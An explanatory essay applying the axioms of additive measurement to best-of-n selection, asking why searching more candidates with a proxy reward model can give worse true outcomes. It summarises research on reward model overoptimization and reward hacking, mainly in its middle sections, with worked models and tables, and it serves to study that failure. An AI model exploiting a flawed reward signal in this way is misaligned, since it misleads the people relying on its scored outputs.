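# When more search gives worse results: which axiom of additive measurement fails

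## What must be true before amounts of search can be added like lengths?

Extensive measurement applies to properties whose amounts combine so that their numbers add. Length and mass are the standard examples. A two-metre rod laid end to end with a three-metre rod spans five metres. The theory of extensive measurement dates from the late nineteenth century and concerns which facts about rods, weights or other objects justify giving them numbers that add.

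Search looks like something we could measure in the same way. In its simplest form, best-of-n, someone draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. An employer does this by testing n applicants and hiring the top scorer, and a programmer does it by having a computer generate n answers and keeping the one a scoring rule rates highest. Most people would call testing sixteen applicants twice as much search as testing eight. Yet a larger search can give a worse result, for instance when the very highest scores go to applicants who have trained for the test and neglected the job. Doubling the number of applicants doubles the cost of testing them, but it is less clear that it doubles, or even increases, anything that shows in the result.

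### How rods get their numbers

Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky (1971), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Foundations of Measurement*, build length from two things that anyone can observe. The first is a ranking. When two rods lie side by side, flush at one end, the one that sticks out at the other end is longer. The second is concatenation, the operation that combines two things into one. For rods, this means laying them end to end in a straight line. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, describe how mass works the same way on a pan balance. The pan that drops holds the greater mass, and putting two objects in the same pan concatenates them.

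Copies give the word "twice" its meaning in measurement. When a rod a and a perfect copy of it are laid end to end, the pair gets twice the number of a only because it consists of two copies of a. A metre stick is a row of a thousand copies of a one-millimetre rod. If a rod b reaches past the 480th mark but stops short of the 481st, its length is between 480 and 481 millimetres, and using copies of a shorter rod would narrow that range.

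Write x∘y for the concatenation of x and y. The counting yields an additive representation, a function φ from objects to numbers with two properties:

- x ranks at least as high as y exactly when φ(x) ≥ φ(y);
- φ(x∘y) = φ(x) + φ(y).

Any two such functions for length differ only by a positive multiplier, which depends on the choice of unit, so a rod that is twice as long as another in centimetres is also twice as long in inches.

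The procedure assumes that if b stops short of the 481st mark, it also stops short of every later one. This is true for lengths because adding another copy always makes the row longer. If rows of copies began to shrink after a certain point, b might match the row at 480 copies and again at 700, and there would be no reason to choose one number over the other as its length. Search has the same problem if its results first improve and then get worse, because ten candidates and a thousand could then lead to equally good results.

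### The six axioms

In 1887 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz stated assumptions under which additive measurement works, and in 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder published an improved theory. Narens and Luce list six properties that closely resemble Hölder's.

1. Weak order: any two objects compare, with ties allowed, and the ranking is transitive, so that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.
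2. Monotonicity: if x ranks at least as high as y, and z at least as high as w, then x∘z ranks at least as high as y∘w. In particular, adding the same rod to both sides never reverses a ranking.
3. Restricted solvability: if x ranks above y, there is some z so small that y∘z still ranks below x.
4. Positivity: x∘y ranks above x and above y.
5. Associativity: (x∘y)∘z ties with x∘(y∘z), so the grouping makes no difference.
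6. The Archimedean condition: however short x is and however long y is, enough copies of x in a row exceed y.

Hölder's own assumptions were stronger. According to *Construction of Numerical Functions*, the second chapter of the 1971 treatise, he required, among other things, that any two objects can be combined and that there is no smallest object. Later versions relax both requirements. An additive scale can still exist when only some pairs can be combined, as when a large enough load would collapse a pan balance or a budget for testing applicants would run out.

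Five of the six axioms are necessary, meaning they must hold wherever an additive representation φ in positive numbers exists. For example, monotonicity must hold because if φ(x) ≥ φ(y) and φ(z) ≥ φ(w), then φ(x) + φ(z) ≥ φ(y) + φ(w). Since φ is additive and preserves the ranking, x∘z ranks at least as high as y∘w.

Solvability is the only axiom on the list that can fail when an additive scale in positive numbers exists. It is a structural axiom, which means that it limits the collections of objects the theorem covers. Suppose a box holds only two-metre and three-metre rods, in any quantity. A three-metre rod is one metre longer than a two-metre rod, and no rod or combination of rods from the box is short enough to fit into that gap. Solvability fails, but the lengths still add. Luce and Suppes report in *Representational Measurement Theory* that Fred Roberts and Luce did without the axiom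 in 1968 by restating the Archimedean condition.

### Negative amounts

Positivity is necessary only when the representation must use positive numbers, as it does for lengths and masses, which are all greater than zero. Electric charge can be negative. Combining a charge of +3 with a charge of −5 gives −2, which ranks below the original +3. Positivity fails here, but the numbers still add and preserve the ranking. An additive representation that allows negative values is called a signed scale.

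If monotonicity or weak order fails, no additive φ can represent the ranking, even one that takes negative values. Suppose monotonicity fails because x ranks above y, but x∘z ranks below y∘z. Then φ would have to satisfy both φ(x) > φ(y) and φ(x) + φ(z) < φ(y) + φ(z). Cancelling φ(z), whatever its sign, leaves φ(x) < φ(y), which contradicts the first inequality. If weak order fails because x ranks above y, y above z and z above x, then φ(x) would have to be greater than itself. If it fails because some pair can't be compared, φ would still rank that pair, since any two real numbers can be compared.

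A theorem by Krantz and colleagues, restated in the university course notes *Notes on Extensive Measurement*, covers closed extensive structures, in which every pair of objects can be combined. An additive representation in the real numbers exists if and only if the structure satisfies weak order, associativity, monotonicity and an Archimedean condition. The values are all above zero if and only if the structure is also positive. Dropping positivity alone therefore removes only the guarantee that the values are positive.

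Two of the axioms need a stronger wording for this to hold. Narens and Luce state monotonicity in only one direction, which would allow x to rank above y while x∘z ties with y∘z. No additive scale can allow that, because φ(z) cancels here too and leaves φ(x) = φ(y). Where positivity and the other axioms hold, they rule this case out. Without positivity, it has to be ruled out explicitly. The course notes, like Luce and Suppes, do this by stating monotonicity in both directions: x ranks at least as high as y exactly when x∘z ranks at least as high as y∘z.

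The Archimedean condition changes too. The simple wording is false for charge, because copies of a negative charge never add up to more than a positive one. The replacement compares differences instead. If x ranks below y, then for any u and v there is a number n such that n copies of x together with u rank no higher than n copies of y together with v. In other words, a small difference repeated often enough makes up for any head start. For example, if x is −4, y is −3 and x has a head start of 10, then −4n + 10 is no greater than −3n once n reaches 10.

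*Construction of Numerical Functions* also contains an older method for building a signed scale, which many authors now call Hölder's theorem. It applies to ordered groups, in which every object has an opposite that cancels it. One assigns values to the objects above the neutral element by counting, gives the neutral element zero, and gives each object below it minus the value of its opposite. Charges have opposites, but searches do not, because no second search can undo the first one's testing of candidates. The theorem on closed structures therefore suits search better.

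### Searches in place of rods

Applying Helmholtz's and Hölder's axioms to search is an inference, since neither man had search in mind. The inference depends on what one takes the objects, the ranking and the concatenation to be.

The objects are best-of-n searches of different sizes that draw from the same source of candidates and use the same score. A perfect copy of a search is another search of the same size with fresh candidates. The candidates must be fresh because testing the same eight applicants again adds nothing, much as a rod cannot be laid end to end with itself.

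The ranking is by true outcome, which is how good the result is by the standard that matters. For the employer, this is how well the new employee does the job. The test score is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in used to pick the result. Suppose six applicants come in two batches of three, with test scores of 61, 74 and 58 in the first batch and 80, 66 and 71 in the second. An employer who searches only the first batch picks the applicant with 74, and one who searches all six picks the applicant with 80. If the applicant with 74 would have been the better employee, the larger search has led to a worse hire. One such case could be bad luck, so the ranking has to compare the average true outcome over many repetitions of each search.

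If the ranking were by proxy score, more search would not give a worse result. The highest of six scores is never lower than the highest of any three of them, and on average it is higher as long as scores vary. More search can give worse results only because the search selects a result by its proxy score, while the ranking uses a different quantity.

That leaves concatenation, for which there are two reasonable operations. Pooling combines the candidates from both searches and chooses the best of all m + n. Nesting chooses the best of m winners, each the best of n, and so gives the best of mn. With the six applicants, nesting a search of two with a search of three means taking the winners of two batches of three, 74 and 80, and choosing the better. The result, 80, is also the best of all six, and three batches of two would have led to the same hire. Pooling the same two searches would cover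 only five applicants.

| First search | Second search | Pooled | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Suppose that every extra candidate improves the average true outcome at least a little. Pooling then has the additive representation φ(n) = n. Nesting has φ(n) = log n, because log(mn) = log m + log n. Both functions give the same ranking, but "twice as much search" is incomplete until one says how the searches combine. Two copies of a search of four make a search of eight under pooling and a search of sixteen under nesting. Krantz and colleagues make a related observation about rods. If someone recorded e to the power of each length instead of the length itself, concatenation would correspond to multiplication, and this record would fit the rods equally well. For nesting, the plain count of candidates is a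 multiplicative record of this kind, and taking its logarithm makes it additive.

Diminishing returns don't invalidate either scale, because the axioms depend only on how the searches rank. If the average outcome goes from 50 to 60, 65 and 67 as the search grows from one candidate to two, four and eight, the gains shrink, but each search still ranks above the one before.

Pooling a search with a single candidate adds one to its size, but under nesting a single candidate is the neutral element. The best of four winners, each the best of one, is the best of four, and log 1 = 0. Strictly, then, positivity fails for nesting even when search behaves perfectly, so it makes sense to ask about positivity only for searches of two or more. With that restriction, solvability fails, as it did for the box of rods, because nesting a search of two with any other allowed search gives at least four candidates,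 which is too many to stay below a search of three, though the logarithms of the search sizes still add.

Associativity holds under both operations, because grouping changes neither the sum nor the product and the average outcome depends only on the total number of candidates. The Archimedean condition is hard to test. Krantz and colleagues admit that it is unclear what would count as evidence against it, since it may be impossible to exhibit an infinite row of copies. That leaves weak order, monotonicity and positivity as the axioms a disappointing result can call into question. Suppose sixteen applicants give a worse hire, on average, than eight. Eight pooled with another eight then ranks below each of its parts. Eight nested with two also makes sixteen and ranks below the eight, so positivity fails under both operations. A signed scale could accommodate that loss, but only if the same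 results did not also violate monotonicity or weak order.

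## What happens to the true outcome as more candidates are searched?

Best-of-n selects by proxy score alone, so whether a larger n also improves the true outcome depends on how true quality varies with the score, above all among the highest scorers. When a language model generates the candidates, they are n independent answers to one prompt. The proxy score then usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer.

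### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose all of an employer's applicants have the same ability, 70 points, and each test score is 70 plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. Any single score is right on average. But the highest of eight scores averages about 77, and the highest of a hundred about 82.5, because the top scorer tends to have a lucky error. Either way, the employer hires someone with an ability of 70. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n.

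The winner's curse doesn't by itself make a larger search worse. Let ability vary too, normally and independently of the errors, around an average of 70 with a standard deviation of 5. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, then gives the average ability of applicants with score s:

average ability = 70 + (s − 70) × V / (V + W),

where V is the variance of ability and W the variance of the errors. Here both are 25, so half of any lead over 70 is real. The best of eight applicants scores about 80 on average and has an ability of about 75. The best of a hundred scores about 88 and has an ability of about 79. The overestimate has grown from 5 points to 9, yet the larger search still makes the better hire.

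The true outcome gets worse with more searching only if errors come to dominate the highest scores. Suppose a clerical mistake gives one applicant in a thousand a perfect score, regardless of ability. An employer who tests many thousands of people will almost certainly hire one of these applicants. Their ability averages 70, the same as for all applicants, so the gains from searching disappear. If the perfect scores go instead to people who trained for the test and neglected the job, a large enough search does worse than hiring at random.

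To put this in general terms, rank every candidate the source could produce by proxy score. Let u be a candidate's percentile, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let r(u) be the average true outcome at that percentile. All n candidates fall at or below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average true outcome of best-of-n is

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

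With one candidate, all percentiles count equally. As n grows, the weight shifts toward the top percentiles, and the winner's percentile averages n/(n + 1). Khalaf and colleagues work through a case in which r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. It rises until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. The integral equals a constant times n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). A single random candidate gives 0.19 on average. The average peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, returns to exactly its one-candidate value at 156, and is down to 0.03 at a thousand.

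### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the decline for language models. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then generated candidates with a language model, selected the one that a proxy scored highest, and treated its gold score as the true outcome. As the number of candidates grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

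They plotted the gold score against a measure of how far selection shifts the distribution of answers, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution P and a reference distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

In words, draw x from P, take the logarithm of how many times likelier x is under P than under Q, and average over many draws. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For best-of-n, P is the distribution of winners and Q that of single random candidates. A candidate at percentile u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely under P, and the average of log u among winners is −1/n. As long as no scores tie, it follows that

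KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. This depends on n alone, though it does not add exactly under either pooling or nesting.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the average gold score, in standard deviations above a single random answer. The coefficient α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β how strongly further search pulls it back. The peak is at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for easy arithmetic, that is d = 2, so the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147.

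| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | d | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Searching ten candidates here gives as good a true outcome as searching about 7,500. The decline is slow relative to the number of candidates, since going from 147 to 60,000 loses only a third of the gain.

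The researchers chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it on searches of up to 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing than if they had chosen it after seeing all the data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so R declined more gently with them. The formula makes R fall without limit, so it can't hold at every n for an outcome that has a worst possible value. In the worked case, R doesn't drop below zero until about 24 million candidates, far outside the range tested.

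Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They varied the number M of comparisons in the proxy's training data from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest average gold score across all n. This score grew roughly in line with √log M, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range, so more data improves the best result only slowly. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

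### Four possible shapes

Khalaf and colleagues ask which curves are possible at all. They call their first theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", reward hacking being the usual name for a rise in the proxy score that comes with a worse true outcome. The theorem covers any selection method with one adjustable quantity, such as n, under three assumptions:

- More search shifts probability towards higher scores. For two searches of different sizes, the density of the larger divided by that of the smaller rises strictly with the score.
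- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the amount of search is continuous and strictly increasing in the score. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + log u.
- The true outcome is bounded and never negative. Adding a constant to a bounded outcome takes care of the second part.

The theorem allows four shapes for the average true outcome as the number of candidates, n, grows: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and a steady fall. Only the steady rise guarantees the positivity axiom, which requires two searches combined to rank above either one alone. Despite the theorem's name, the average does not have to decline. For example, if r(u) = u, the average is n/(n + 1), which keeps rising as n grows.

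Even the limit of one turning point is too strong for these assumptions. Suppose the true outcome is 1 for candidates between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 1 again between the 99.9th and 99.999th, and 0 everywhere else. All three assumptions hold, and

f(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 0.99999ⁿ − 0.999ⁿ.

The true outcome peaks at 0.61 with 3 candidates, falls to 0.05 with 45, climbs to about 0.95 near 4,650, and then falls again. The proof has a gap because it applies a theorem about averages of one fixed function to a function that changes with the number of candidates, n. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if r(u) turns at most once as the score rises. A proxy that goes wrong only at the highest scores therefore gives at most one turning point, while a proxy that goes wrong over several separate ranges of scores can give more.

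*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out when each shape occurs for answers that are either right or wrong. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and q the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. Going from one candidate to two changes the chance of selecting a right answer by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), which is a gain exactly when q is above one half. With very many candidates, the result depends on whether the highest scores belong to right or wrong answers, and q no longer matters. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, the top score eventually comes from the kind with the wider spread.

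| Shape | Average score of right answers | Spread of their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | higher than for wrong answers | as wide or wider |
| Rise, then fall | higher | narrower |
| Fall, then rise | lower | wider |
| Steady fall | lower | as narrow or narrower |

Suppose half of all answers are right. Right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A right answer then outscores a wrong one 71% of the time, and a second candidate lifts accuracy from 50% to 60.5%. Yano and colleagues estimate where the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one by

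n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)),

which is e², or about 7 candidates. This is a rough marker and not the exact turning point. Beyond it accuracy sinks towards zero, even though the proxy picks correctly from most pairs.

Pairwise accuracy is still useful when a method is judged by its win rate, which is how often its answer beats one drawn at random from the source. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if the proxy makes few pairwise errors, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves a win rate about as high as any method that draws and scores candidates can. The guarantee depends on that choice of n, and the true outcome can still decline with too many candidates.

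### Which shapes turn up in experiments

Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxies to see what happens in practice. They used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to generate 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and took their gold scores from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters each on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs of answers, with or without 25% noise in the labels, and repeated every combination four times.

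In some runs the true outcome rose and then fell, and this pattern was more marked when the labels were noisy or there were few pairs. In others it fell from the start, so the best policy was to pick one answer at random. In a few runs with noisy labels, it fell or stayed flat and then rose late, which the researchers call reward grokking and do not explain. The proxies were tiny by current standards, so these runs are better evidence that the patterns occur than of how common they are.

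In a separate experiment, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and deliberately damaged a proxy. They set its scores equal to the true scores, except among the top scorers, whose order they reversed. They then compared best-of-n with a softer rule that picks one of the n candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. With only the top 5% reversed, the softer rule, tuned using true scores, beat best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 candidates on. A proxy that is perfect for 95% of candidates can therefore still lead to poor choices in a fairly small search.

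### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues suspected that the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a related idea by lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. Their approach, which they call caution, applies a principle from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) called pessimism, which means assuming a low value wherever an estimate is uncertain.

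They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network's error is larger on answers unlike the ones it trained on, so the error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The new score is the reward model's score minus a multiple of that error, and selection otherwise works as in best-of-n.

The answers came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). The network trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, both in per cent.

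| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Adding the penalty to the reward model's score removed about four fifths of the drop in accuracy on GSM8K, half on BigBench-Hard and a quarter on MATH-500. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as improving at every step, but their figures include a drop of 1.5 points, which is small enough that it may not be real. The winner's curse also inflates the highest accuracy, because it is the best of several measurements.

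In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. One wrong answer set out its steps at length but halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, but the penalty moved it down to 996th.

A control experiment supports the idea that the reward model's blind spots matter. When the network learned to imitate a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original method.

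Unfamiliarity is probably only part of the cause. The wrong laundry answer also ignored the required format, and the penalty may help partly by favouring answers in the right format. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty did much better without the reward model than with it, which suggests the reward model's scores were misleading there even among fairly familiar answers.

Sriraman and Block penalise any selection that makes some answers much more likely than they were in the source. They prove that, if the proxy makes few pairwise errors and the penalty is well tuned, the guaranteed win rate no longer falls as n grows. The candidates and the proxy are the same as in best-of-n, so whether more search hurts depends on the selection rule as well as the proxy.

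## Which pattern of results shows that positivity or monotonicity fails?

Positivity fails when a search gives worse results than a smaller search it contains. A scale that allows negative values can still fit those results if monotonicity holds, but the size of the drop doesn't show whether it does. For searches built from identical units, monotonicity fails if adding units improves the outcome at some points and worsens it at others.

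### Two units against one

Let the unit be a search of some fixed size, such as one candidate, and let f(n) be the average true outcome of n units pooled. Suppose two units do at least as well as one. By monotonicity, the ranking survives when n − 1 more units join each side:

f(2) ≥ f(1) implies f(2 + (n − 1)) ≥ f(1 + (n − 1)), which is f(n + 1) ≥ f(n).

If two units do at least as well as one, monotonicity gives f(n + 1) ≥ f(n) for every n, so the outcome never falls. If one unit does at least as well as two, it gives f(n) ≥ f(n + 1) for every n, so the outcome never rises. One of these cases must apply, because any two averages can be compared. A turning point requires both a rise and a fall, so one at any n shows that monotonicity fails.

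Binder (2016), in *Non-Anomalous Semigroups and Real Numbers*, proves a more general version. It covers any collection with an associative way of combining elements and a strictly monotonic ranking, meaning that if x ranks above y, then x∘z always ranks above y∘z. Binder calls x positive if x∘x ranks above x, and negative if x∘x ranks below x. A positive x raises the rank of anything it is combined with. Because x∘x ranks above x, a∘x∘x ranks above a∘x for any a, and cancelling the last x leaves a∘x above a. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that a negative x lowers the rank of anything it is combined with. An x that is neither positive nor negative leaves the rank unchanged.

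If monotonicity holds, the effect of adding a given search has the same sign however much search has already been done. The hundredth candidate is a copy of the second, so if the second improved the result, the hundredth can't make it worse. When results improve with more search and then decline, the sign of the effect depends on how much search came before, so monotonicity fails.

Three sizes are enough to refute monotonicity if the middle one gives the best or the worst average and the differences are too large to be chance, so an experimenter doesn't have to locate the turning point. The gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured rose and then fell, so they refute monotonicity for pooling. Khalaf and colleagues found some curves that fell from the start, which are compatible with monotonicity over the range tested, and a few that fell first and rose late, which are incompatible with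 it.

### What a steady fall leaves standing

If every extra unit makes the average worse, φ(n) = −n is an additive representation, because it ranks the searches correctly and −(m + n) is the sum of −m and −n. Monotonicity holds in both directions, and positivity fails for every pair. A value of −8 means that one search of eight candidates is equivalent to eight pooled searches of one, just as an eight-metre rod is as long as eight one-metre rods laid end to end. It doesn't mean that the outcome is eight times as bad as with one candidate.

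We can say that positivity alone fails only if we replace the simple wording of the Archimedean condition, as is done for electric charge. In Binder's version, enough copies of a positive element rank above any other positive element, and enough copies of a negative element rank below any other negative element. Results that get steadily worse with more search satisfy this version, and they also satisfy the one in *Notes on Extensive Measurement*, which compares differences.

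Binder's own condition for a scale in the real numbers, negative values included, is slightly stronger because it rules out pairs of elements that differ by an infinitely small amount. Suppose x ranks above y and both are negative. The pair is infinitely close if n copies of y rank above n + 1 copies of x for every n, so that the gap between them never adds up to one extra copy of x. In a steady fall, let x be a search of eight and y a search of nine. When n is 8, eight searches of nine and nine searches of eight both make 72 candidates, so they tie and the pair is not infinitely close.

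When all the searches are copies of one unit, positivity implies monotonicity. *Construction of Numerical Functions* includes a lemma that, given positivity, m copies of a thing rank at least as high as n copies exactly when m is at least n. Adding the same number of copies to both therefore can't change which ranks higher. So if a curve made of identical units violates monotonicity, it also violates positivity, but it can violate positivity alone.

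### A source with one fake in a hundred

One simple model can show all three results. In its basic version, one candidate in 100 is a fake, with the top proxy score and a true value of 0. The other 99 have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the proxy measures correctly. Khalaf and colleagues built a similar model by reversing a proxy's order among the top scorers and leaving the rest unchanged.

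A search of n candidates contains no fake with probability 0.99ⁿ. In that case it picks the best of n evenly spread values, which averages n/(n + 1). If it contains even one fake, it picks a fake and gets 0. The average true outcome is therefore

f(n) = 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

| Candidates (n) | Chance of no fake | Average if no fake | Average true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
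| 2 | 0.980 | 0.667 | 0.653 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 9 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.822 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.952 | 0.779 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.980 | 0.593 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.990 | 0.362 |

Early on, each extra candidate noticeably raises the best genuine value. Later there is little left to gain, but the risk of a fake keeps growing. To find the peak, divide each average by the one before it:

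f(n + 1)/f(n) = 0.99 × (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² − 1).

This is above 1 when (n + 1)² is below 100, which means n is below 9. It equals 1 when n is 9, so searches of 9 and 10 tie, and it is below 1 for larger n.

Two candidates beat one, so monotonicity would require the curve never to fall, but it falls from the eleventh candidate on. A search of 9 also beats a search of 1, by 0.822 to 0.495. Adding 50 candidates to each reverses the ranking, since the resulting search of 59 averages 0.543 and the search of 51 averages 0.587.

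Another test is to copy each search. A second lemma in *Construction of Numerical Functions* uses monotonicity to show that if a ranks at least as high as b, then n copies of a rank at least as high as n copies of b. One search of 9 candidates does better than one search of 1, but ten pooled searches of 9 (90 candidates) average 0.400, while ten pooled searches of 1 (10 candidates) average 0.822.

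If each search has a number that depends only on its rank, no formula, additive or otherwise, can give the number of a pooled search from the numbers of its parts. Searches of 9 and 10 tie, so they would have the same number, and pooling one more candidate with each would have to give equal results. But this gives searches of 10 and 11, which don't tie. Narens and Luce proved in 1976 that a structure lacking only associativity still has a numerical scale, with some operation other than addition, but their theorem assumes monotonicity, so it doesn't apply here.

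Which axioms fail depends on the share of fakes. If the share is p, adding one candidate to a search of n raises the average as long as p(n + 1)² is less than 1. With no fakes, the average always rises and both axioms hold. With one fake in 10,000, it peaks at 99 and 100 candidates, and with one in a million, at 999 and 1,000. Once fakes make up more than a quarter of the source, even a second candidate lowers the average. At 30%, for instance, the averages for one, two and three candidates are 0.350, 0.327 and 0.257, and they keep falling. Only positivity fails in that case, and −n still works as a signed additive scale, whereas a source with one fake in a million has no additive scale once the searches are large enough.

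### How the unit and the range change the verdict

Suppose a testing agency accepts applicants only in batches of ten, and one applicant in 100 is a fake, as before. The smallest search is now ten applicants, and the averages for one to five batches are 0.822, 0.779, 0.716, 0.653 and 0.593. Every extra batch lowers the average. For these searches, monotonicity holds, positivity fails, and minus the number of batches is an additive scale. An employer who tests applicants one at a time and never tests more than nine sees the average only rise and finds no violation of either axiom.

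| Unit | Range | Average true outcome | Failed axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 1 to 9 | rises throughout | none |
| 1 candidate | 1 to 100 | rises, then falls | positivity and monotonicity |
| 10 candidates | 10 to 100 | falls throughout | positivity |

All three rows describe the same source, proxy and curve. The turn vanishes with batches of seven as well as ten. With batches of seven, the average falls from 0.816 for one batch to 0.811 for two, and keeps falling. Batches of six still show the turn, with averages of 0.807 for one batch, 0.818 for two and 0.791 for three.

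The verdicts are compatible because monotonicity and positivity are both claims about every search in a collection, so leaving some searches out can remove counterexamples but never create them. If monotonicity fails for batches of six, it fails in every larger collection that includes those batches. The finding that only positivity fails is less secure, because a smaller unit or a wider range may introduce a counterexample to monotonicity. Anyone who reports that finding should therefore state the unit and the range.

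The smallest possible search matters for the same reason. Khalaf and colleagues predict the shape of a curve from r(u), the average true outcome at each percentile of proxy score. Their rule predicts a rise followed by a fall if r rises at the very bottom of the scores and falls at the very top. Suppose that r climbs linearly from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the scores, then falls linearly to 0 at the top. The rule predicts a turning point, but the average outcomes for one, two and three candidates are 0.500, 0.367 and 0.278, and they keep falling as candidates are added. The formula for f(n) peaks at less than one candidate, which is smaller than any search someone could run. Anyone who used the rule here would blame monotonicity when only positivity has failed.

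### When searches nest

If the unit is a search of k candidates, n nested units make a search of kⁿ. Suppose k² does at least as well as k. Nesting n − 1 further units with each side gives

f(kⁿ⁺¹) ≥ f(kⁿ) for every n,

and the rest of the argument runs as before. A turning point among the powers of k refutes monotonicity for nesting.

In the fake-candidate model with k = 2, searches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 have averages of 0.653, 0.768, 0.820, 0.801 and 0.703. Two nested units have a higher average than one, so under monotonicity each further unit should raise the average, and the decline after 8 refutes this. Nesting units of different sizes also reverses the order. A search of 3 has a higher average than a search of 2 (0.728 against 0.653), but when each is nested with a search of 10, the resulting search of 30 has a lower average than the search of 20 (0.716 against 0.779).

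Which axiom fails also depends on the unit and on how searches are combined. Pooling two searches of 5 gives 10 candidates and raises the average from 0.792 to 0.822. Nesting them gives 25 candidates and lowers it to 0.748, and further nesting lowers it more. With units of five, the same curve violates monotonicity under pooling but only positivity under nesting. A steady fall under nesting still allows the additive representation −log n.

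If searches of every size are available, monotonicity requires any curve that eventually falls steadily to have fallen from the start. Suppose a search of size a did at least as well as a smaller search of size b. If each is nested with the same search of size n, monotonicity requires the search of size a × n to do at least as well as the one of size b × n. But when n is large enough, both lie on the falling part of the curve, where the larger search does worse. By the same argument, a curve that eventually rises steadily must have risen from the start.

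This argument can fail if the zigzag never ends. If searches ranked by the number of prime factors in their size, counting repeats, then 4 would beat both 3 and 5, and 8 would beat both 7 and 9. Monotonicity would still hold despite the turning points, because nesting adds the numbers of prime factors. However, no plausible source of candidates would produce such a ranking, and pooling would reveal it immediately.

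### Searches that are not copies of one another

The turning-point proof depends on identical units. Without them, a rise and a fall can occur while monotonicity holds.

Suppose a careful proofreader and a careless one search different chapters of a long book for errors. In each chapter, the careful one removes three errors, while the careless one finds none and miscorrects two passages that were right. The true outcome is the number of errors removed minus the number introduced, so the careful proofreader contributes +3 per chapter and the careless one −2. Their contributions add.

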